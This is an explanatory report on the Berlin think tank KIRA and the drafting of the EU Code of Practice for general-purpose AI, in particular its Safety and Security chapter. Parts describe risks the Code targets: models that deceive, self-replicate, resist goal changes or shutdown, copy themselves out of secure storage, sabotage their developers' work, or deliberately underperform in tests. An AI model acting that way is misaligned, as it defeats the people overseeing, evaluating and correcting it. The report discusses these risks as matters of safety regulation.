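# The KIRA Center and the EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI

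## KIRA, the AI Act and the start of the drafting, 2023 to autumn 2024

The KIRA Center is a small think tank in Berlin that works on AI policy. Its founder and executive director, Daniel Privitera, was one of nine independent experts who led the writing of the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code, published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary document that AI companies can use to show they comply with the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many different tasks and be built into many different products. The Safety and Security chapter covers only the most advanced of these models.

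Privitera runs KIRA, which has its own views on regulation, and he also sat, as an individual, on a team that had to turn other people's comments into a text the European Commission would accept. These two roles make it easy to overstate KIRA's part in the Code. KIRA's views go back to 2023, when the EU's institutions were still arguing over whether the AI Act should cover general-purpose AI models at all.

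### The organisation

KIRA, short for *Zentrum für KI-Risiken und -Auswirkungen* (Center for AI Risks and Impacts), is a gUG, a German charitable limited company that can be set up with very little capital. Most public information about its size and finances comes from its own declarations in the register of organisations that lobby the German parliament and federal government. In its first entry, the Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (January 2024), KIRA said it was founded in 2023. It described its purpose as studying the effects of advanced AI on society, helping politicians and the public understand the technology, and bringing science, politics, business and civil society together to discuss its opportunities and risks.

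The Lobbyregister's current entry, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), lists Privitera, Philip Fox and Anton Leicht as the people who lobby for KIRA. Leicht worked for a member of the Bundestag until December 2022. Fox has a doctorate in philosophy and, according to Tech Policy Press' *Philip Fox*, is a co-author of the International AI Safety Report, which is a multi-government review of the science and has Privitera as a lead writer. KIRA declared that it lobbies only on its own behalf and that it received no public grant above 10,000 euros in 2025.

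The figures for earlier years come from the Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (April 2024; 2025). Organisations report amounts as ranges and name only donors who gave more than 10,000 euros and more than a tenth of the total.

| | 2023 (March to December) | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time posts in lobbying | 2.00 | 1.20 | 2.25 |
| Spending on lobbying (euros) | 20,001–30,000 | 40,001–50,000 | 110,001–120,000 |
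| Total donations (euros) | 70,001–80,000 | 140,001–150,000 | 170,001–180,000 |
| Named donors (euros) | GTR Foundation (30,001–40,000); Reinhard Wiesemann (10,001–20,000) | Reinhard Wiesemann (50,001–60,000); Joel Richard (40,001–50,000); GTR Foundation (30,001–40,000) | GTR Foundation (110,001–120,000); Reinhard Wiesemann (30,001–40,000); Mercator Stiftung (10,001–20,000) |

The posts cover only lobbying work, so KIRA's whole staff may be larger, but it is still a very small organization. In 2025, the GTR Foundation gave between 61 and 71 percent of the donations KIRA received.

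### What KIRA wanted from the AI Act

KIRA set out the aims of this lobbying on the Lobbyregister page *AI Act* (2024). According to KIRA, the Act originally covered only conventional, "narrow" AI, such as driver assistance in cars. KIRA wanted it to cover general-purpose AI too, with binding rules that included duties of transparency and evaluation. It wanted providers, the companies or bodies that develop models and place them on the EU market, to be responsible for meeting these rules, rather than users alone. When negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023 that contained such duties, KIRA urged the German government to vote for it in the Council, where the member states sit.

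KIRA wrote this account of its own lobbying afterwards. It joined the Lobbyregister on 2 January 2024, after the December compromise. In April 2024 its entry mentioned only binding rules for general-purpose models and systems "wie ChatGPT"; a later version added the points about provider responsibility and the German vote. KIRA attached no position paper on the AI Act, but it did attach papers for its two other registered projects, a German AI security institute and more computing capacity for AI in Germany.

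On 24 November 2023, during the negotiations, the German news service Table.Media published *AI Act*, an interview with Privitera by Visser (2023), under the headline "We should limit strict rules to the strongest AI models". In it, Privitera also explained why he thought letting developers in the United States write their own rules would harm Europe.

He was speaking two weeks after the talks had broken down. Parliament, Council and Commission settle their differences over a bill in closed meetings called trilogues. Tech Policy Press recounted that on 9 November objections to any regulation of foundation models came up in a technical committee of the Council, and that Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. "Foundation model" was the usual term in that debate for what the final Act calls a general-purpose AI model. The resistance came mainly from Germany,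 France and Italy, which were under pressure from their national AI companies. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported that the three governments circulated a joint paper on 18 November. In it they called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", as quoted in Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023).

They reasoned that the danger lies in what people use AI for. Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation* summarised the paper as saying that the law should therefore regulate applications rather than the underlying technology. Fortune (2023) explained that makers of foundation models, such as OpenAI, would regulate themselves, while companies that offered "high-risk" applications would face stricter rules. The European Parliament took the opposite position, which the German AI Association (2023), an industry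 body, described as horizontal obligations, meaning duties for every developer of a foundation model, whatever its size.

The position in Privitera's headline falls between these two. He rejected self-regulation but wanted the strict rules to apply to only a few models. This is consistent with KIRA's broader call for binding duties on general-purpose AI if every provider has some light duties and "strict" refers only to heavier ones for the makers of the strongest models. The Act ended up with roughly that structure, but this is not evidence that KIRA brought it about. In 2023 KIRA was a few months old, spent at most 30,000 euros on lobbying, and was one voice in a dispute among governments.

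### What the Act requires, and what it leaves open

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models were to apply twelve months later. The European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, summarizes the rules in its *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024).

Article 53 requires all providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the authorities on request, give information to companies that build the model into their own products, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

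Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and assess and mitigate the systemic risks. They must also protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattack, and track and report serious incidents.

Much therefore depends on how the Act defines "systemic risk". Under Article 3(65), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which means capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society at large. It must also be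 able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that others build on it. The AI Office paraphrased this more loosely in its call, as if a link to high-impact capabilities, a wide reach and serious harm were alternatives. The Act's wording always requires the link to high-impact capabilities, so a harm that an ordinary model could cause equally well would not count.

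Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act also presumes systemic risk when the computation used to train a model exceeds 10^25 floating point operations (ten trillion trillion elementary calculations). A provider above this threshold can try to show that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, based on factors such as the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can access. Only a handful of models met the threshold in late 2024, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The Act provides for adjusting the threshold over time, but Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that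 whether to do so was still in dispute in April 2026.

The Act does not specify how many tests are enough, which risks a provider should look for, or how secure the stored model must be. For most products, EU law settles such questions with harmonised standards, technical norms that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. No such standards existed yet for general-purpose AI models, although the duties would apply within a year. CSIS noted that AI safety was a young field, that few providers had the expertise to manage such models, and that practices such as a risk management system were not yet common.

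Article 56 required the AI Office to encourage and facilitate a code of practice that would spell out providers' duties. A provider may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. A provider that does not follow the Code is still bound by the duties and must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means. The AI Office and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, would assess whether the finished Code was adequate. The Commission could then give it general validity across the EU or, if it was inadequate, issue common rules of its own.

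In November 2023, the three governments had also asked for codes, but to replace statutory duties. Under Article 56, the code interpreted duties set by the statute. On that point, the outcome was much closer to what KIRA had wanted.

### The drafting begins

The AI Office opened its call for participants on 30 July 2024, with applications due by 25 August. Academics and other independent experts could also volunteer as chairs or vice-chairs, and the AI Office would choose among them for expertise, ability and independence. Chairs and vice-chairs were unpaid, had to declare any interests related to the Code, and could have no financial or other interest that might affect their impartiality. Their main task was to synthesise other people's submissions into successive drafts.

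The AI Office launched the process at an online meeting on 30 September. Nearly 1,000 people from model providers, other companies, civil society and academia attended, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), and a public consultation had already drawn almost 430 submissions. The participants formed a plenary with four working groups. Sharing4Good's repost of the Commission's announcement, under the same title, lists those in charge.

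| Working group | Chairs | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert | Rishi Bommasani, Céline Castets-Renard |
| 2. Risk identification and assessment | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
| 3. Technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
| 4. Internal risk management and governance | Marietje Schaake | Markus Anderljung, Anka Reuel |

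The nine people in groups 2, 3 and 4 became the drafters of the Safety and Security chapter. Privitera worked under Bengio, a deep learning pioneer and Turing Award winner, and alongside Rajkumar, a Cambridge doctoral researcher who had helped found the UK's AI Safety Institute while advising the British government. Their group had to work out which technical measures a provider should take against systemic risks, including protecting the model itself against theft or attack. Group 2 was responsible for deciding which risks counted as systemic.

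The plan was for three rounds. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explained that participants could comment on each round's draft during a working group meeting or in writing within two weeks. Model providers, as the Code's main addressees, also had their own workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs, the first on 23 October 2024. The AI Office expected a final text in April 2025.

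### Whose views are on record

According to the European AI Office, independent experts took part "as individuals rather than as representatives of their respective organisation", so Privitera's appointment did not give KIRA a seat. As vice-chair, he signed statements jointly with others. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, for example, opens with a statement from the chairs and vice-chairs of all four groups. A joint statement is fair evidence of what Privitera was willing to put his name to, but weaker evidence of what he would have written alone, and little evidence of what his colleagues in Berlin thought.

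The Code itself is even further removed from KIRA. Peukert's university, Goethe University, drew on his experience as co-chair of the copyright work in its article *AI Regulation Made in Frankfurt*. The experts coordinated every draft with the Commission's hierarchy before releasing it, and sometimes received detailed comments. According to the article, the Commission's influence "can hardly be overstated". Providers and other interested parties also made numerous requests for private meetings with the drafters, and Peukert kept a public diary of his meetings because he saw a risk of undue influence and of damage to reputations. A passage on technical mitigation, Privitera's field, also went through three group leaders, the participants' comments and the Commission's review before anyone outside could read it.

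A comment on the drafts from KIRA would be better evidence. Other organisations published theirs, including the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which issued recommendations on the first draft. Searches in German and English for KIRA, Privitera, Fox and Leicht found no such document, but they did not cover KIRA's own website, which may hold one. If KIRA did not comment, the reason may be that a vice-chair who had to weigh submissions impartially could hardly welcome one from his own staff, but this is a guess. KIRA's three registered lobbying projects do not include the Code either, but this is weak evidence because the register covers lobbying of the German parliament and government, and the Code was an EU matter.

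The work KIRA published under its own name in these months dealt with the German state. Three weeks after the kick-off, Privitera and Leicht (2024) complained in *Germany needs bundled expertise in AI* that other countries were recruiting technical talent and setting up AI security authorities while Germany showed far too little determination. They thought this urgent partly because Germany still had to implement the AI Act. Fox and Leicht (2025) returned to the theme in *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht* the following March, when the drafters in Brussels were already on their third draft.

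## Three drafts and the objections to them, November 2024 to spring 2025

Between November 2024 and March 2025 the chairs and vice-chairs published three drafts of the Code. All thirteen, including Privitera, signed each draft's opening statement. From the second draft on, they attached short notes to most of the commitments, explaining what they had changed and which complaints they were answering. The notes are a useful guide to what companies disliked, although they give the drafters' own account of the complaints and do not name the companies.

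### The first draft, 14 November 2024

The European Commission published the first draft with an opening statement in which the chairs and vice-chairs admitted that the draft was "light in detail". They had only begun work in October, and they wanted agreement on the structure before filling it in. They hoped to write a Code that would also suit the models of 2025 and later, and warned that they might still add, remove or change measures. They included boxes of open questions where they had no answer yet.

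The draft has 22 numbered measures, 17 of them for providers of models with systemic risk. Providers that sign the Code would treat six risks as systemic: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over autonomous models; the automation of AI research; large-scale persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale illegal discrimination. They may also identify others, such as large-scale privacy infringements. The drafters had not settled what makes a risk systemic and asked participants for criteria. They also asked how the list should deal with AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

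On technical mitigation, the subject of Privitera's working group, the draft set out a method but did not specify a level of protection. Each provider would write a Safety and Security Framework describing how it manages systemic risk. The framework would sort dangerous capabilities into tiers of severity and match each tier with safeguards, such as changes to the model's behaviour, filters around the model, or tools that help others defend themselves. Security measures would protect the model's unreleased weights, the numbers learned in training that someone would need to copy it. The draft also left open which cybersecurity standard should apply.

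The text on outside evaluation was similarly vague. Providers would ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office or third-party evaluators. The drafters asked when such testing was appropriate, who counted as a suitable evaluator, and how to account for how few existed so far.

### The second draft, 19 December 2024

The second draft appeared five weeks later. In the opening statement of the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs and vice-chairs called it a "work-in-progress" and warned participants that they might still drop suggestions they had adopted, and that they might not yet have reached the passages left unchanged. They had received 354 submissions on the first draft and concentrated on clarifications, missing detail and proportionality, rather than on making the parts fit together.

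The text now contained 21 numbered commitments, 19 of them for models with systemic risk. Many included sample performance indicators. One, for example, was the percentage of copies of unreleased model weights that had the required protections, with a target of 100 percent.

The drafters cut the main list of risks to five by moving automated AI research into the entry on loss of control, which they renamed "loss of human oversight". Large-scale discrimination stayed on the list, but now covered only the model's own tendencies, not deliberate misuse. The entry on manipulation still mentioned "risks to fundamental rights or democratic values" and gave election interference as an example. Signatories committed only to "considering" the risks on a second list, which included privacy infringements, surveillance, child sexual abuse material, infrastructure failures and harm to democratic processes.

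The AI Office added its own box to this part of the draft. It pointed out that systemic risk has to mean the same thing for every provider, including those that do not sign the Code, so some of the list might belong in the Office's guidelines instead.

The drafters split mitigation into a safety commitment and a security commitment, and were more prescriptive about security. For safety, they named six techniques that signatories were "encouraged to consider", including filtering training data, training a model to refuse certain requests and restricting access to vetted users. They explained that the field had few solutions known to work and that a fixed list might become outdated or even counterproductive. For security, they set a level, SL3, on a scale by the US research organisation RAND. Protection at that level should stop well-resourced attackers who are not backed by a state. The draft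 listed what this would include, from encrypting stored weights to background checks on staff.

External evaluation became a conditional commitment. A provider needed external assessors before release if it could not show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess a risk itself. A provider that searched in good faith and found nobody suitable could rely on its own assessment and explain why.

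### The third draft, 11 March 2025

LexisNexis' *Commission experts publish third draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dated the third draft to 11 March. In the opening statement of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs and vice-chairs wrote that they had focused on simplifying and streamlining the text after 336 submissions on the second draft, but thought it still lacked the clarity and coherence they expected of the final version. The third draft had 2 commitments for all providers and 16 for those with systemic-risk models. The chairs and vice-chairs also removed the performance indicators and told readers not to expect them back.

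The draft came with an explainer and two FAQs on a separate website. Vice-chair Alexander Zacherl, who runs *Code of Practice* (2025), a site with the final text, describes them there as the chairs' and vice-chairs' answers to questions from many stakeholders. In a joint introductory note to the third draft's safety section, the nine drafters, including Privitera, described the section as "one way in which leading AI companies can comply with the AI Act".

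The main list of risks now had four entries, because the drafters had removed discrimination from it. They restored the name "loss of control" because participants had found it clearer. They also rewrote the entry on manipulation to focus on people being led into decisions that cause large-scale harm, and removed the references to democratic values and elections.

The third draft was firmer about safety mitigations. Signatories "shall, as necessary" implement mitigations "such as" those listed, whereas the second draft had only encouraged them to consider some. SL3 remained the minimum for security, but most of the specific precautions became "illustrative examples". The drafters attributed this change to complaints that the earlier version was too prescriptive. They also tightened the security requirements in two ways. Providers had to guard against the model itself as an insider threat,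 in case it tried to copy itself elsewhere or sabotage their work. They also had to work towards and implement the stricter SL4 if they foresaw more capable attackers, which the second draft had only encouraged.

The drafters reversed the rule on outside evaluation. From 2 November 2025, providers would need independent assessors to examine every systemic risk they had identified before releasing a model, unless the model was at least as safe as one already on the market. A provider that could find no qualified assessor could still release the model, but would have to count the missing assessment as an additional uncertainty when deciding whether the risk was acceptable.

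### What the providers objected to

Companies objected most sharply to outside evaluation. According to the drafters' note in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, providers argued that there were too few capable evaluators, that outside evaluation could be unnecessary and onerous, and that it might lead to "a de facto pre-approval regime". Other participants wanted mandatory testing before every release. The drafters replied that a provider would submit the results only at deployment and could disagree with the assessors. The fear of pre-approval was exaggerated under that wording, since this commitment gave neither the assessor nor the AI Office a veto.

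The related complaint, that the drafts asked for more than the Act does, is harder to dismiss. Article 55 requires state-of-the-art evaluation but does not mention outside assessors. The drafters relied on their interpretation of Recital 114, but in EU law recitals help interpret the articles and do not create duties. The drafters had a reasonable case that a provider that tests its own frontier model without the necessary expertise is not evaluating it to the state of the art. That argument supports outside help where the provider lacks expertise, which was one of the two conditions in the second draft, but it gives less support to the third draft's general rule.

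The second draft would have required providers to publish their frameworks and model reports, with redactions. The drafters gave way on this in the third draft, which required publication only where it was necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. They noted that publishing such documents was already common in the industry, but said the change would "better align with the AI Act".

Much of the remaining criticism concerned paperwork. Providers complained that repeated checks on whether they were following their own frameworks would produce documents without making models safer. The drafters removed one of the two required checks and tied re-evaluation to triggers such as a material change in risk, instead of requiring it every six months. They gave providers until November 2025 to find outside assessors, and confirmed that a provider could turn down an assessor who would not protect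 trade secrets, even if that left the provider without an assessor.

These concessions show that companies influenced the text, which was the purpose of the consultation. The notes refer only to "providers" and "stakeholders", so it is unclear from the concessions whether American firms had more influence than others. Companies gained more freedom in how to meet the security goal than in the goal itself. The SL4 rule and the general rule on outside assessors became stricter in the same round, which would be unexpected if industry pressure had simply been weakening the draft.

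### The dispute over fundamental rights

The shortened list of risks brought protests from a different direction. The table shows how the drafts treated the risks at issue.

| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale discrimination | On the main list | On the main list, without deliberate misuse | Select if foreseeable and specific to high-impact capabilities |
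| Privacy infringements | Optional | Must consider | Same as discrimination |
| Child sexual abuse material | Open question | Must consider | Same as discrimination |
| Harm to democracy | Named under manipulation; otherwise optional | Named under manipulation; otherwise must consider | Same as discrimination |

A week after the third draft appeared, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, published *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). It pointed out that the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly names fundamental rights, and that Recital 110 gives bias, discrimination and harm to privacy as examples. None of these was among the four selected risks.

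Civil society groups objected in a joint letter, published by CDT (2025), that the drafters had reduced risks to fundamental rights, and the risk of child sexual abuse material, to voluntary matters in an appendix. They thought this would make the Code unfit as a model for later technical standards, and that it departed from the international scientific report on AI safety, which includes such risks. Privitera could work on both texts without real contradiction, because a scientific review can discuss any risk of general-purpose AI, while the Code had to apply a legal definition.

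Lawmakers who had negotiated the AI Act also wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for the file. In their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), they accused the drafters of confusing which models are powerful enough to fall under the systemic-risk rules with which risks the providers of those models must assess. The first question depends on a model's capabilities. For the second, the lawmakers argued, the Act's test is a model's reach or its negative effects, with no further narrowing by severity or significance. They asked Virkkunen to reject the Code if it did not protect health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy.

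The drafters had written in a note to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that they had "sharpened" the list to risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. They considered the removed risks serious, but wrote that other parts of the AI Act or other laws, including the EU's data protection regulation and its Digital Services Act, dealt with them better.

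The first of these reasons has a firm basis in the Act. The link to high-impact capabilities is part of the Act's definition of systemic risk, so the drafters did not take it from the rules on which models are covered, as the lawmakers suggested they had. A much weaker model can also discriminate against job applicants. But this only justifies leaving out particular harms, not rights as a category. Ordinary models can help with cyberattacks too, yet the drafters kept that risk and limited it to large-scale, sophisticated attacks. They could have tried the same with discrimination or surveillance.

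The second reason is weaker, because nothing in Article 3(65) exempts a risk that another law also covers. The argument is still a sensible way to set priorities, since data protection law may well be the better tool against many privacy harms.

The critics also overstated how voluntary the assessment of rights risks was under the third draft. If a provider could reasonably foresee another systemic risk specific to its model's high-impact capabilities, the draft said it "shall" select that risk for assessment. But the provider made this judgement itself, considering the appendix only "as appropriate", and the drafters wrote of additional risks that providers "may choose to assess". Scenarios, estimates of likelihood and harm, and outside evaluation were required only for risks the provider had selected, so a company that saw no systemic risk to fundamental rights would have had no outside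 assessor looking for one under this commitment.

### How the final text settled it

The final text partly addressed the critics' objections. Appendix 1.1 of the *Code of Practice* lists risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, along with risks to public health, safety and public security, as types that providers must consider. When a provider compiles its list of possible systemic risks, it "will draw upon" examples that include discrimination, privacy, democratic processes and child sexual abuse material, which is firmer wording than "as appropriate". But the four risks that every signatory always assesses did not change, and discrimination did not return as a separate entry.

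The drafters also changed the test for deciding which possible risks are systemic. The third draft had listed the Act's own criteria together with others, such as how fast a harm spreads and whether it can be reversed. The final version treats the three criteria from Article 3(65) as essential and the others as only "contributing" characteristics. This addresses part of the lawmakers' complaint about narrowing, though it keeps the link to capabilities that they had objected to. The entry on manipulation again mentions harm to democratic processes and fundamental rights.

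A provider can still consider all five types, conclude that no rights risk meets the three essential criteria, and then assess only the four specified risks.

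## The final Safety and Security chapter, July 2025

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) contains ten commitments, down from sixteen in the third draft. Most of the technical standards are in four appendices.

| Final commitment | What it took over from the third draft |
|---|---|
| 1. Safety and Security Framework | Framework; assessment along the model's lifecycle; adequacy assessments; part of notifications |
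| 2. Risk identification | Risk identification |
| 3. Risk analysis | Risk analysis; independent external assessors |
| 4. Risk acceptance | Risk acceptance |
| 5. Safety mitigations | Safety mitigations |
| 6. Security mitigations | Security mitigations |
| 7. Model Reports | Model Reports; part of notifications |
| 8. Allocation of responsibility | Allocation of responsibility; non-retaliation |
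| 9. Serious incident reporting | Serious incident reporting |
| 10. Documentation and transparency | Documentation; public transparency |

Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025) described the reduction as consolidation rather than removal. That is mostly right, but protection for whistleblowers became weaker. The third draft had a separate commitment not to retaliate against workers who report systemic risks to the authorities. In the final text, non-retaliation is one of seven examples of what a "healthy risk culture" might look like. The drafters also dropped a promise to offer the AI Office clarifications, for instance in interviews, when it asks for them.

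### Writing the framework and finding the risks

A provider starts with its framework (Commitment 1), which sets out when the provider will run lighter tests during development, what level of risk it will accept, which safeguards it would need at each level, and who is responsible. The framework must also include an estimate of when the provider will build a model that reaches the next level of risk. The provider must approve the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. It reviews the framework every twelve months, or earlier if, for example, a serious incident casts doubt on it. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the drafters took a higher-level approach here than in the third draft and removed some very prescriptive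 provisions.

The provider next identifies the systemic risks of its model (Commitment 2). Four are compulsory:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making it much easier for malicious people to obtain or use such weapons.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. Possible causes include deception, self-replication and resistance to having its goals changed.
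- Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
- Harmful manipulation: the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

The provider must also search for other systemic risks, drawing on examples that include concentration of power, "non-human welfare", and the risks to fundamental rights that critics of the drafts had raised. For each risk it identifies, it writes scenarios of how the harm could occur.

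### Analysing the risks

Under Commitment 3, the provider gathers information that does not depend on its own model, such as incident data and forecasts, and tests what the model can do. It then builds a risk model, which traces the steps from a capability to a harm. If a test shows that a model can find flaws in software, for instance, the risk model has to cover who might use that ability, against which targets, and what could stop them. Finally, the provider estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, either as a number or in words such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high".

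Appendix 3 requires test results to be reproducible and to be a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the laboratory. Testers must put at least as much effort into drawing out the model's abilities as a relevant attacker would, and must reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms.

They should also have access to the version with the fewest safety mitigations, because testing a model that refuses to help with a weapon shows little about what it could do if someone removed the refusals.

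The Safety and Security chapter gives at least 20 business days as an example of adequate time to design, run and analyse an evaluation for most risks and methods. This is only an example, so a provider could defend a shorter test, but it would need a reason.

The final chapter kept the third draft's general rule on outside evaluation, along with its exceptions for models "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one and for providers that cannot find qualified evaluators. A public call open for 20 business days would count as a proper search.

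### Deciding, and adding safeguards

Under Commitment 4, the provider decides whether the risks are acceptable. For the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It also needs a safety margin, in case its tests missed something or its safeguards fail. If a risk is unacceptable, the provider must add safeguards and assess the risk again, and where necessary hold back, restrict or withdraw the model.

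The provider decides how much risk is acceptable. In *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Henry Papadatos contrasted this with American aviation, where the regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. He conceded that regulators could not yet set such limits for every AI risk because the methods are too immature. The tiers still require a company to commit to limits before it knows the results for its next model.

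Safety mitigations (Commitment 5) change what the model does or who can use it. They must withstand deliberate attempts to get around them. The chapter lists eight examples, up from six in the second draft, but none is compulsory.

Security mitigations (Commitment 6) protect the model against theft and unauthorised access. The third draft required RAND's SL3 level as a minimum. Under the final chapter, each provider sets its own "Security Goal", naming the attackers it intends to withstand, which Freshfields presented as a shift to a self-defined standard. However, the glossary requires every goal to cover outside attackers "roughly comparable to ten experienced, professional individuals in cybersecurity", who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on the operation and already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company. SL3 was meant to stop much the same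 kind of attacker, so the minimum changed little when the drafters removed the label. They also dropped the explicit duty to move up to SL4. A provider that expects attacks by states must still plan for them, but no longer has to meet a named level of protection.

As in the third draft, the provider must also guard against insider threats, including those from the model itself. Appendix 4 lists precautions, such as keeping a register of every stored copy of the model's parameters. A provider can replace most of these with alternatives that achieve the same objective. Models less capable than one that anybody can download are exempt from Commitment 6, since a thief would gain little from them.

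### Reporting, and what happens after release

Before release, the provider writes a Model Report (Commitment 7) explaining why the risks are acceptable and what conditions would make them unacceptable. The report also contains the test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports by outside evaluators. The provider should send it to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The provider can send the full version up to 15 business days later, when the public may already be using the model, if the AI Office has an interim report and considers the provider to be acting in good faith.

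Commitment 8 requires providers to assign responsibility for overseeing the management of systemic risk, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that it is adequate. A large provider can satisfy this partly by giving the monitoring role to an executive who does not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is a report on how to interpret this commitment, with a detailed checklist for dividing up the roles.

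Commitment 10 requires the provider to keep technical documentation for at least ten years after release. It also retains the third draft's limited rule on publishing summaries of the framework and Model Reports.

Under Commitment 3, the provider must continue monitoring the model after release. It must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

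If something goes badly wrong, Commitment 9 sets deadlines for a first report to the AI Office, counted from when the provider learns of its model's involvement:

| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of secure storage | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
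| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The provider then sends updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

### An example: the modest update

Suppose a provider released a model in spring, after completing the whole process and sending the AI Office its Model Report. In autumn it wants to release an update that answers faster and writes better prose. If the update counts as "similarly safe or safer", the provider does not have to obtain an outside evaluation, give independent evaluators free access after release, or publish a summary of the Model Report. The provider must still do its own assessment, but it can reuse the parts of the old one that remain appropriate.

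The comparison works risk by risk, so take cyber offence. The spring model can serve as the "safe reference model" because it has completed the process, the provider knows it well, and there is no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. (A model released before 10 July 2025 could serve too, even if it had never been through the process.) Appendix 2.2 then sets three tests:

1. The provider must not reasonably foresee a materially different risk scenario. Faster answers would probably not create one, but a new ability to work unattended for days might.
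2. The update must score no higher than the spring model on any of the relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error.
3. There must be no known difference, for example in architecture, tools or safeguards, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has risen.

Vice-chair Zacherl's unofficial website, *Code of Practice*, has slightly different wording from the Commission's PDF for the benchmarks and the known differences. Zacherl tells readers to rely on the PDF.

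Suppose the update matches the spring model on two benchmarks but scores 46 percent instead of 40 on a third, which measures how often a model can exploit known software flaws. If repeated runs usually differ by about one point, the gap is too large to be normal variation. The update may still qualify for the exemption, because the provider may disregard "minor increases in capabilities" that do not materially increase the systemic risk. The provider might find that the update makes fewer formatting mistakes on easy tasks but still fails all the hard ones. That would be a reasonable argument for keeping the exemption, and the provider would have to make it in the Model Report.

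If the update can instead exploit serious flaws that the spring model could not, the argument fails. The provider must then have outside evaluators test the update for cyber offence before release, and offer independent evaluators access afterwards. If the update is among the provider's most capable models, the provider also cannot use the exemption from updating its report every six months, because that exemption requires a pass on every identified risk. The provider can still skip outside evaluation for the other risks if the update passes the tests for them.

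A lot depends on the words "minor" and "material", which the drafters did not define. Once an update has been through the process, it can become the reference for the next one, so small gains could add up over several releases. The risk tiers offer some protection against this because they are based on a model's capabilities, not on how it compares with its predecessor.

### How the drafters and others judged the result

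In the joint statement, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters called the chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world" and thought it could be a starting point for global standards. They also wrote that it had required "difficult trade-offs" and "dealing with challenging legal constraints", but didn't specify them. One example may be the retreat on publishing safety documents, which they had earlier explained as better alignment with the Act. Privitera signed the statement with the other eight, and the rest of it was largely requests to the Commission.

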